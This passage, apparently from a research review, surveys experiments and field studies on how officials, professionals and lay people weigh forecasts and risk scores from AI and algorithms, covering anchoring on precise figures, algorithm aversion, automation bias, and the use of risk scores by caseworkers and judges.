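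How an agency should respond to this effect depends on its cause. If precise numbers anchor people more strongly because they make their source seem competent, telling officials that an AI forecaster's exact figures come from averaging several runs should help. That warning may do little if the cause is that people adjust from precise numbers on a finer mental scale.

### From prices to probabilities

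Precision probably matters less for probability forecasts than for prices. The asking prices in these experiments had up to eight significant digits, but a percentage seldom has more than two or three. People also treat an asking price as a bargaining move, and there is no correct answer to how much they would pay for a house. A forecast is supposed to be an honest estimate of an outcome that will become known. The official also already has her own estimate of 60%, whereas the buyers probably had no figure in mind before they saw the price.

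Gaertig and Simmons found that adding a range to a forecast made people slightly more likely to follow it, which also gives some reason for doubt. But both groups saw the exact best guess, so the study did not cleanly test the effect of precision.

An experienced intelligence officer who receives a bare "37.4%" might dismiss it as naive, much as the salespeople dismissed €27,837.63. But an AI forecaster usually supplies a page of reasons with its number, and in the car experiment a few brief reasons from the seller were enough to restore the influence of a very exact price. If officials react in the same way, a plausible explanation could lead them to accept a more precise forecast than the evidence supports.

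### Early experiments with machine forecasts

Researchers began measuring how machine forecasts influence human forecasters before language models could forecast well. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) analyzed an eight-month tournament on geopolitical and economic questions, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on a given date. Some participants saw a statistical model's forecast beside a chart of past data, and others saw only the chart.

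Abeliuk and colleagues estimated that people gave the model an average weight of 0.14 and their own view 0.86. They did not know what people thought before seeing the model's forecast, so they used the second group's forecasts as a substitute. They then estimated the weights by fitting a pattern to the data. If everyone in the first group moves 14% of the way towards the same number, their average moves 14% of the way and the spread of their forecasts shrinks by 14%.

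More skilled forecasters gave the model about twice as much weight as less skilled ones (0.15 against 0.07 in the baseline case of the main analysis). They were also better at recognizing the questions on which the model beat most people. Both groups gave the model more weight when it agreed with what they probably already thought, and Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that this confirmation bias was stronger than anchoring. However, they tested anchoring only indirectly, by checking whether the model had less influence on more uncertain questions, and did not vary the model's forecast itself. Their method also cannot separate forecasters' distrust of the model from confidence in their own views.

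In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran the first large experiment with a language model (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to make forecasts.

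The average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the first assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the result. Without it, the reductions were 41% and 29%.

A bad forecast may help by giving people the right order of magnitude. When the researchers directly asked the overconfident assistant how many commercial flights would be in operation on December 31, its answer was 46% too high. Yet the people who used it had an average error less than a tenth of the control group's on that question. Few people know whether to guess thousands or hundreds of thousands of flights. But an official estimating the chance that a ceasefire will collapse already knows that the answer lies between 0 and 100%, so she has less to gain from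 a bad number.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the numbers. The control group's assistant gave no forecasts, but it was also a less capable model and did not discuss how to forecast. People with the newer model could have benefited from its knowledge, its reasoning or its numbers. To isolate the effect of the numbers, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same model and reasoning but no numbers. Both this study and the tournament also predate AI systems that forecast about as well as superforecasters, so officials now may give machine forecasts a different weight than participants did then.

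### Professionals and an AI's percentages

A more recent experiment tested professionals who estimate percentages as part of their work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

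In their final estimates, participants gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier answer and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 on images they had to judge within ten seconds and 0.41 on the others. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but people who averaged two sources they trusted about equally would produce nearly the same weights. The AI still had some influence when its estimates were poor, but participants could not always have known which estimates were poor.

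The design may also exaggerate the AI's influence. Suppose a pathologist sees an image with 40% tumor cells and at first answers 20%. Two weeks later she would probably give a figure closer to 40% even without help, because part of her first error was due to chance. If the AI's estimate is also near 40%, the change will look like the AI's influence. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much of the shift happens anyway. The screen also showed which cells the AI had detected, so participants were reacting to more than the AI's numerical estimate.

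On average, the AI made the estimates more accurate. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less favorable when the question was whether tumor cells make up at least the 25% that a common genetic test requires, which matters in treatment. In 38 of 560 judgments, participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Likewise, a forecast could make an official's estimates more accurate on average and still push some of them to the wrong side of the threshold at which she would evacuate her staff.

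Tumor percentages are facts that someone can check by counting cells, whereas a ceasefire forecast is a probability. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study that is closer to forecasting, in which general practitioners used an AI to help assess patients' risk of cancer. The doctors gave the AI's advice an average weight of about 0.54. Both figures are well above the 0.14 in the forecasting tournament, so professional experience does not make people ignore a machine's number, although the tasks and machines differed greatly.

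### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

How much weight an official gives a forecast depends partly on how much she trusts her own judgment. In the pathology experiment, people relied less on the AI if they had more experience or felt surer of their first answer.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar pattern in a task without numbers. Two hundred Americans planned four events, such as a staff retreat, and could ask for an AI's suggestions. People who were confident in their own planning asked for advice less often and copied less of it, while those who were confident in the AI did the opposite. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers chose at random who received advice, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

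The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. In the first study, people who asked for advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it. People chose whether to ask, so the advice may not have caused the whole difference. But the result suggests that an official could anchor on an AI advisor's list of considerations as well as its number. If the AI's reasons for its 37% forecast leave out a split among the rebels, she may be less likely to think of it herself.

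People use advice well only when their confidence matches their ability. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the chance that each person was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's percentage estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was well calibrated and more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. The researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

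Seeing the AI's percentages raised the share of faces that people put on the correct side of 50% from 65.5% to 72.4%. But 68% of the people who saw them would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer. People who saw the AI's figure came within a point of it only 6% of the time, compared with 2%, by coincidence, for people who could not see it. People therefore rarely copied the AI, and most gave a very good advisor too little weight.

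People gained more from the AI if they had an accurate idea of their own ability. Those who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, because they overrode it, and underconfident people did relatively badly when it was wrong, because they followed it. About 80% of the participants were overconfident when they worked alone.

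Judging strangers' ages is very different from judging foreign policy, but Friedman's surveys found that overconfidence was even more widespread among national security officials. If officials use advice as these participants did, most will adjust their estimates too little towards a good AI forecast. A new desk officer who underrates her own knowledge may do the opposite and give up a sound estimate of 60% because the AI advisor's forecast is 37%.

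## Following or discounting advice because it comes from a machine

If an AI produces a forecast of 37%, an official may give it more or less weight for that reason alone. To test for this, researchers give people identical advice and vary only its stated source. People favor algorithms in some experiments and avoid them in others. In most of these experiments, the "algorithm" is a statistical model or just a label on the advice, and few involve language models.

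### Four reactions to a machine's advice

Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than when the same advice seems to come from a person. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative, often after seeing the algorithm err. Automation bias means relying too much on an automated system, which leads people to act on its mistakes (errors of commission) or miss things it fails to flag (errors of omission). Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

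The table shows how each might affect the official in the foreign ministry, who starts with a 60% estimate that the ceasefire will collapse.

| Reaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithm appreciation | She moves to 50% after a 37% forecast from an AI advisor, but only to 54% after the same forecast from an analyst. |
| Algorithm aversion | She stays at 60% although the AI advisor has a much better record than she does. |
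| Automation bias | She adopts 37% despite new reports that both armies are moving up artillery, or she overlooks another failing ceasefire because the system sent no warning. |
| Selective adherence | She distrusts the rebels, so she follows forecasts that they will break an agreement and ignores forecasts that they will keep one. |

A person can prefer an algorithm to a human advisor and still make too little use of it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave 671 people advice on a visual estimation task. Some read that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.24, and the second gave it 0.34. For the best accuracy, the weights should have been about 0.5 for one person's advice and close to 1 for the combined estimate of 314.

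A busy official might show automation bias by copying a mistaken forecast and algorithm aversion by dismissing a sound one, though she could not show both towards the same piece of advice. Selective adherence could cause both errors if the mistaken forecast fit her existing views and the sound one did not. The average weight she gave to advice might then look reasonable even though she had used both forecasts badly.

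### Before and after people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used applicants' test scores, essays and other details to predict how each had later ranked among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

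Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw the results. Others watched the model make 15, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus in the next round.

The model was the better bet. Among people who saw both sets of practice predictions, the model was off by 23 points on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat them. The same thing happened when the alternative was another person's predictions, and in a different task where the model's average error was only about half that of the participants. (In one of the four studies that made this comparison, the difference was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win.)

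The participants in the first study also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves, from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. If the students' ranks were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who always predicted 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and the model did only slightly better. But the participants did worse than the model, and seeing their own mistakes barely changed their confidence in themselves.

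Logg and colleagues instead studied people who had not seen how the algorithm performed. When 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The team found similar gaps for predictions of songs' chart positions and of whether one stranger would find another attractive. The team also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, these researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

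The two sets of findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms, but to lose confidence more quickly after seeing an algorithm make mistakes than after seeing a person make them.

People's willingness to follow an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is another person's judgment or their own. Logg and colleagues used one of Dietvorst and colleagues' tasks, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. An official who rejects an AI advisor's forecast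 may therefore be overconfident in her own judgment rather than averse to machines.

The effect of feedback may depend on the kind of forecast. Harvey and De Baets report in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that earlier studies found the opposite pattern when people forecast a series from its past values. But those studies measured how far people moved towards advice, while studies like Dietvorst and colleagues' had people choose between forecasters. Harvey and De Baets suggest that this difference in method could explain the reversal.

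Even a good AI forecaster will often appear to officials to be wrong. Suppose an official reads 20 perfectly calibrated forecasts, each giving a 10% chance to a different, independent event. There is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of the events happens. If she counts that event as an error, she may lose confidence in a forecaster that could not have done better. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test probability forecasts, but this risk seems at least as great with them, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right.

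### Seventy national security professionals

Logg and colleagues' fourth experiment is unusually close to the situation of an official with an AI advisor. The researchers compared 70 American national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government or its contractors, with 301 lay people recruited online. They recruited the professionals through email lists, with help from a government employee. All but three of the professionals were men, and their average age was 46.

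All participants guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Everyone received the same numbers, but some read that the forecasts came from "an algorithm" and others read that they were the average from participants in a forecasting tournament. The table gives the advice's Brier score on a scale from 0 to 1 (the researchers used a scale from 0 to 2).

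| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.04 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 0.77 |
| Will Britain invoke Article 50, the formal step to leave the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on March 29 | 0.21 |

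Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight regardless of the stated source, less than the roughly 0.30 typical in such experiments. The difference between the groups was moderately large (0.60 standard deviations). If the official gave the AI advisor's 37% a weight of 0.3, she would lower her own estimate only from 60% to 53%.

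Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance to follow the advice made them less accurate. Lay people's final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, and about equally accurate when it came from human forecasters. These results are weak evidence that professionals generally lose accuracy by ignoring advice, because they rest on only three outcomes. Anyone who copied all three forecasts would have had an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, moving towards the advice made people less accurate unless they had started below 12%. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have scored 0.01 on that question instead of 0.77.

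The finding that professionals gave advice little weight does not depend on those outcomes, but the sample was small. Only 61 professionals answered all four questions, about 30 for each source, which is too few to rule out a modest preference for either source. The professionals also had little reason to trust an algorithm they knew nothing about, and in 2016 no AI system had a record comparable to that of the best human forecasters. Still, they also largely ignored good advice from people, the average forecast from a tournament with thousands of participants. They were reluctant to take advice of any kind, and that reluctance would probably extend to advice from an AI.

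Other professionals have been more willing to use advice from a machine. The pathology professionals who estimated tumor percentages gave an AI's figures a weight of 0.44. They could see the image and the cells the AI had detected, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants saw only a number and a label.

### Stated preferences and actual use

What officials say about AI advisors can be a poor guide to whether they will use them. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) report two studies of geopolitical forecasting in which people said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they liked a combination of the two best. But these preferences did not affect how persuasive they found advice from each source. Persuasiveness depended most on how far the advice was from their own first estimate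 and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

If officials behave the same way, an official who says she would never let a machine tell her about a ceasefire might respond to its forecast much as she would to an analyst's. The difference between 60% and 37% would matter more than whether the forecast was labeled as coming from a machine or a person. This is one of the more relevant findings for officials because the questions were geopolitical, although the participants were not making policy.

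Consumer research suggests that the source of advice has a larger effect. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred a human's recommendation when they had to decide whether to accept it, but showed no significant preference between humans and AI when they only evaluated content. The preference for humans was weaker for decisions that felt psychologically distant, such as those with little personal relevance.

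Foreign policy is hard to place on this scale. A ceasefire in a country the official has never visited may feel remote, but a decision about evacuating her own staff will not. The result also means that a demonstration in which officials rate sample forecasts could overstate how readily they will act on one. But people do not always prefer human advice. Logg and colleagues' participants had to give final answers, often for a possible prize, and they gave more weight to algorithms.

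People may also react against a human analyst who uses AI. In August 2024, researchers showed 1,800 American investors a forecast that the S&P 500 share index would return 5% over the next year. They attributed nearly identical text to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or to an AI model. When AI was involved, investors moved their own expectations less far towards 5%, and they considered the AI forecasts less credible. In a follow-up experiment with 600 people, participants found the forecast less credible when they learned, after reading it, that it came from AI.

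The investors knew Goldman Sachs but not the AI model, so comparing the two is not entirely fair. The comparison between analysts with and without AI avoids this problem. It also resembles a common situation in government, where staff consult an AI system before giving an official a forecast. If officials react like these investors, an analyst who mentions the AI will make her forecast less persuasive, so she has a reason not to mention it.

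### Following a machine's mistakes

Low average trust in a machine does not rule out automation bias, because people could still follow it when it is wrong. To test for this, researchers need to give participants advice that conflicts with other evidence or is plainly mistaken.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to follow the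 score or the evaluation.

The table shows how often they followed the score and dismissed the teacher who had the lowest one.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (p = 0.006). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more than a human expert despite contrary evidence.

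The civil servants took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm to help select childcare benefit claims for investigation. One of its criteria was nationality, and officials wrongly accused many families of fraud. Among the 498 civil servants who had not previously known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Publicity about the benefits algorithm may have made officials warier of an unrelated one.

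The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, in this case a negative one. The researchers sometimes gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.083 on a two-sided test). Among civil servants, 5.0% followed the score for the Moroccan name and 8.3% for the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal to the scandal, but the result among citizens may also have been partly due to chance.

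The type of advisor did not clearly change the effect of the name in either study. Despite machines' reputation for neutrality, people did not act on their prejudices more when a score came from a machine than when it came from a consultant. Selective adherence to a geopolitical forecast would more likely depend on an official's views about governments and policies. The forecasting tournament that Abeliuk and colleagues analyzed offers some support, since participants gave a model more weight when it agreed with what they probably already thought.

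These studies are a limited test of automation bias. Participants weighed a single digit against a written evaluation, and more than eight in ten overall dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whatever the source of the digit. An AI advisor usually supplies its own explanation, which may be longer and better written than anything else the official has to read. Participants also made only one decision, so the studies could not show what happens when an official handles dozens of forecasts a week and stops checking them.

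### West Point cadets under time pressure

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people who had only seconds to decide. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether participants read that the advisor had undergone extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

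Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the AI's recommendation against the picture. When the AI was wrong, members of the public changed their answer to match it 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3%). Cadets did so 8.3% of the time (4.4 to 12.1%). These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' odds of following the mistake were about 60% lower than the public's.

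The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The analysis covers about as many rounds as it would if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right would then count as rejecting correct advice because they didn't switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep their answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

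Neither the cadets nor the public cared much whether the advisor was human. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from an analyst. But they switched 8.5% of the time when the advisor was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public responded about equally to both descriptions. The cadets' reaction is more sensible, and it suggests that some officials would pay attention to a statement of how well an AI advisor has performed.

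The cadets' military training and lessons on AI may explain their better results, but the experiment cannot show this. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice compared with the public's 52%, although the adjusted figures account for this.

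When people identify an aircraft, there is a right answer they can check on the screen. An official given a 37% forecast can't check it that way, so she would have to look for mistakes in the reasoning and sources. Errors of omission may be a greater danger in her job, though neither Kahn and colleagues nor Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested them. If the AI advisor monitors 40 ceasefires and alerts her only when the chance of collapse passes 50%, she may stop following the other conflicts herself.

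Rejecting a machine that is right can do just as much harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Does precision count for more from a machine?

Officials might trust an exact figure from a computer more than one from an analyst because they assume it came from a careful calculation. Or they might assume that computers always produce exact figures and read nothing into the extra digits.

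To find out, researchers must vary the source and the format in the same experiment. Zhang and Schwarz did this with prices. They told 112 Americans that a DVD drive sold for $29.75 or for $30 and asked them to estimate what the retailer had paid for it. Some read that this was the price at a major retailer. Others chose three online stores and waited a few seconds while a computer program supposedly calculated the average price.

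| Source of the price | Average estimate below $30 | Average estimate below $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| Computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 |

People stayed much closer to a precise price than to a round one when it came from the retailer, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations, but precision made no detectable difference when the price came from a program that averaged three prices. This fits Zhang and Schwarz's view that people take precision as a sign of what a speaker knows, since the program does not choose how precise to be.

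By this logic, an official would attach less meaning to 37% from an AI advisor than from an analyst. She would be right to do so if the last digit only reflects the averaging of several runs. But the experiment had only about 28 people in each group, and its results for the program are compatible with a moderate effect of precision in either direction.

People may also no longer think of AI as they thought of a price calculator in 2013. A language model writes in sentences, answers follow-up questions and gives reasons for its figure, so an official could easily assume that it chose "37%" over "about 40%" for a reason. Kim et al. report five studies in which consumers trusted an AI's information more, and evaluated it more favorably, when its numbers were precise, though the effect depended on how accurate the information was. The studies concerned marketing, and they do not establish whether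 precision matters more from a machine than from a person.

Another of Zhang and Schwarz's experiments used percentages, although it did not vary the source. Participants read that the fifth-ranked player in a basketball league made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Their average estimate for the eighth-ranked player was 47.3% after the precise figure and 41.0% after the round one. Precision had no significant effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th, presumably because a fraction of a point seemed irrelevant to someone ranked so low. Precision can affect estimates of percentages as well as prices, at least when people think small differences matter. It may have less effect on an official deciding whether to evacuate her staff if she sees no practical difference between 37% and 40%.

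No experiment appears to have varied both the source of a probability forecast (human or machine) and its precision, with officials or anyone else. The existing evidence gives no good reason to expect precision to add more influence to a machine's forecast than to a person's. It mostly suggests that an AI advisor's influence depends on whether officials have seen it make mistakes, what they know about its testing, and how much they trust their own judgment.

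A simple experiment could directly test whether precision adds more weight to advice from an AI than to advice from an analyst. Officials would give a first estimate and then receive a forecast of "37%" or "35 to 39%" from one of the two. Suppose the exact figure raised the weight on advice by 0.05 when it came from the analyst and by 0.15 when it came from the AI, a difference of 0.10. Weights in Logg and colleagues' experiments typically had a standard deviation of about 0.35, so researchers would need roughly 1,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is far more than the 70 professionals in their study, but only slightly more than the 1,345 Dutch civil servants whom Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed.

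## How officials use algorithmic predictions in their work

Participants in experiments on advice usually lose little by following a bad forecast or ignoring a good one. Researchers have also studied officials whose decisions affected real people, mainly judges and caseworkers in employment offices. These officials saw predictions from statistical models, usually as broad risk categories, so the studies show how officials use a machine's prediction but not whether an exact percentage would affect them differently.

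### Caseworkers and predicted unemployment

In 2013, employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested an algorithm that predicted how long each newly unemployed person would take to find work. The aim was to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyzes what happened to 3,183 job seekers and their 86 caseworkers.

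After the first meeting with a job seeker, the caseworker estimated how long that person would be unemployed. In a random half of cases, the caseworker then saw the algorithm's prediction on a "barometer" with colored bands. Each caseworker had cases with and without the prediction, so differences between caseworkers cannot explain the results.

About three months later, the caseworkers gave new estimates for 1,174 of the job seekers. When the algorithm had predicted 90 days or less, caseworkers who had seen the prediction lowered their estimates by about 24 days more than those who had not. Longer predictions had little effect.

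The caseworkers also changed how they spent their time. The table shows the effect of seeing the prediction, in percentage points.

| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | Found work within 3 months | Found work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| Over 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The designers wanted more help to go to the people in the bottom row. Instead, caseworkers held extra meetings with people who the algorithm predicted would find work quickly. Those people found work sooner, and their later earnings were no lower. The differences after 12 months could easily be due to chance. Caseworkers hardly changed their use of sanctions and training programs.

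The algorithm was also much less accurate than its designers had expected from earlier tests. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When it predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference averaged about four days. Caseworkers treated people with short predicted unemployment differently, even though these people were hardly easier to place in jobs than anyone else.

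Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If someone stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor normally cannot tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker did too little. A short prediction on file makes the second explanation look more likely. In a simplified version of their model, a caseworker who wants to match the prediction must shorten the job search by

required reduction = 1 − (predicted duration / duration the caseworker expects without extra help)

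If a caseworker expects someone to be unemployed for 100 days, she would have to shorten the spell by 20% to meet a prediction of 80 days and by 50% to meet a prediction of 50 days. She wouldn't have to shorten it to meet a prediction of 120 days. She also has little reason to try if she can't meet the prediction, so she should work hardest when it is short and she thinks it is achievable. The data fit this, since seeing a short prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points when caseworkers also expected a short spell.

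A more familiar explanation is that caseworkers favor easy cases because these make their results look good. But when caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because caseworkers may have trusted the algorithm more than their own guesses about who was easy to place. Arni and Körtner also assume that supervisors could see the predictions, and did not test what happens when supervisors cannot.

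A forecast may change what an official does even if she does not believe it. Suppose an AI advisor gives one ceasefire a 5% chance of collapse and another 60%. The official might expect more blame if the first one collapses, and so spend her time on it even though the second needs more help. A study that measured only how much weight she gives the advice would miss this effect.

### Judges and risk scores

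In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, along with a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for that recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of all the offenders who received it.

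The scores did not reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, and there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, who get higher scores because they reoffend more often. If judges had followed every recommendation, the likelihood of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

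In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. They interpret the pattern of judges' departures from the algorithm's scores as a sign that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Departing from a score is therefore not necessarily a sign of algorithm aversion. Likewise, an official could accept a 37% chance that a ceasefire will collapse and still keep her staff in the country, because withdrawing them would endanger a peace process she values.

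A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested another score, the Public Safety Assessment, between 2017 and 2019. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal record to rate the risks of a new offense and a missed court date from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, so whether the judge saw the score was essentially random. Judges had other information and could ignore the recommendation.

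*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from the trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar trial with 9,855 cases in Utah. In both trials, the researchers also calculated recommendations for cases in which judges did not see them, to measure how often judges' decisions would differ from the recommendations anyway.

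| Trial | Judge departed from the recommendation, score hidden | Score shown | Usual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 30% | 25% | Judge more lenient |
| Utah | 58% | 52% | Judge harsher |

When judges could see the score, they departed from it about 6 percentage points less often in both places. In Dane County, they departed less often in both directions, so the share of cases with cash bail hardly changed. In Utah, the score made judges more lenient, and they released defendants without bail in 24% of cases, up from 18%. Most disagreements remained. In Utah, when the score favored release without bail, judges still required bail in 72% of cases, compared with 80% when they could not see it.

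Judges in Dane County had good reason to depart from the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that following it every time would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), were also disappointing. Among defendants with a new-offense score of 5, judges released 45% without bail when they could see the score, compared with 58% when they could not. But across all defendants, 28% of those whose scores were shown went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others. Neither this difference nor the changes in missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness were statistically significant.

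Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The score was poor at separating high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, and bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect forecast would have done little for the rest. For the official in the foreign ministry, then, the value of a forecast depends on the decision she faces. A reliable 37% forecast would help her decide whether to evacuate her staff, because leaving protects them if the ceasefire collapses. It would help her less in deciding whether to send an envoy if envoys rarely save ceasefires.

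Imai and colleagues make a related criticism of risk scores. The scores predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, so two defendants can have the same risk even when bail would prevent one from offending and make no difference to the other. They compared Utah judges' decisions with and without the score, varying how much weight they gave to the downsides of bail and crime. The more weight they gave to the downsides of bail itself, the more the results favored showing judges the score. Whether the score improved decisions therefore depended partly on value judgments, which predictions can't provide.

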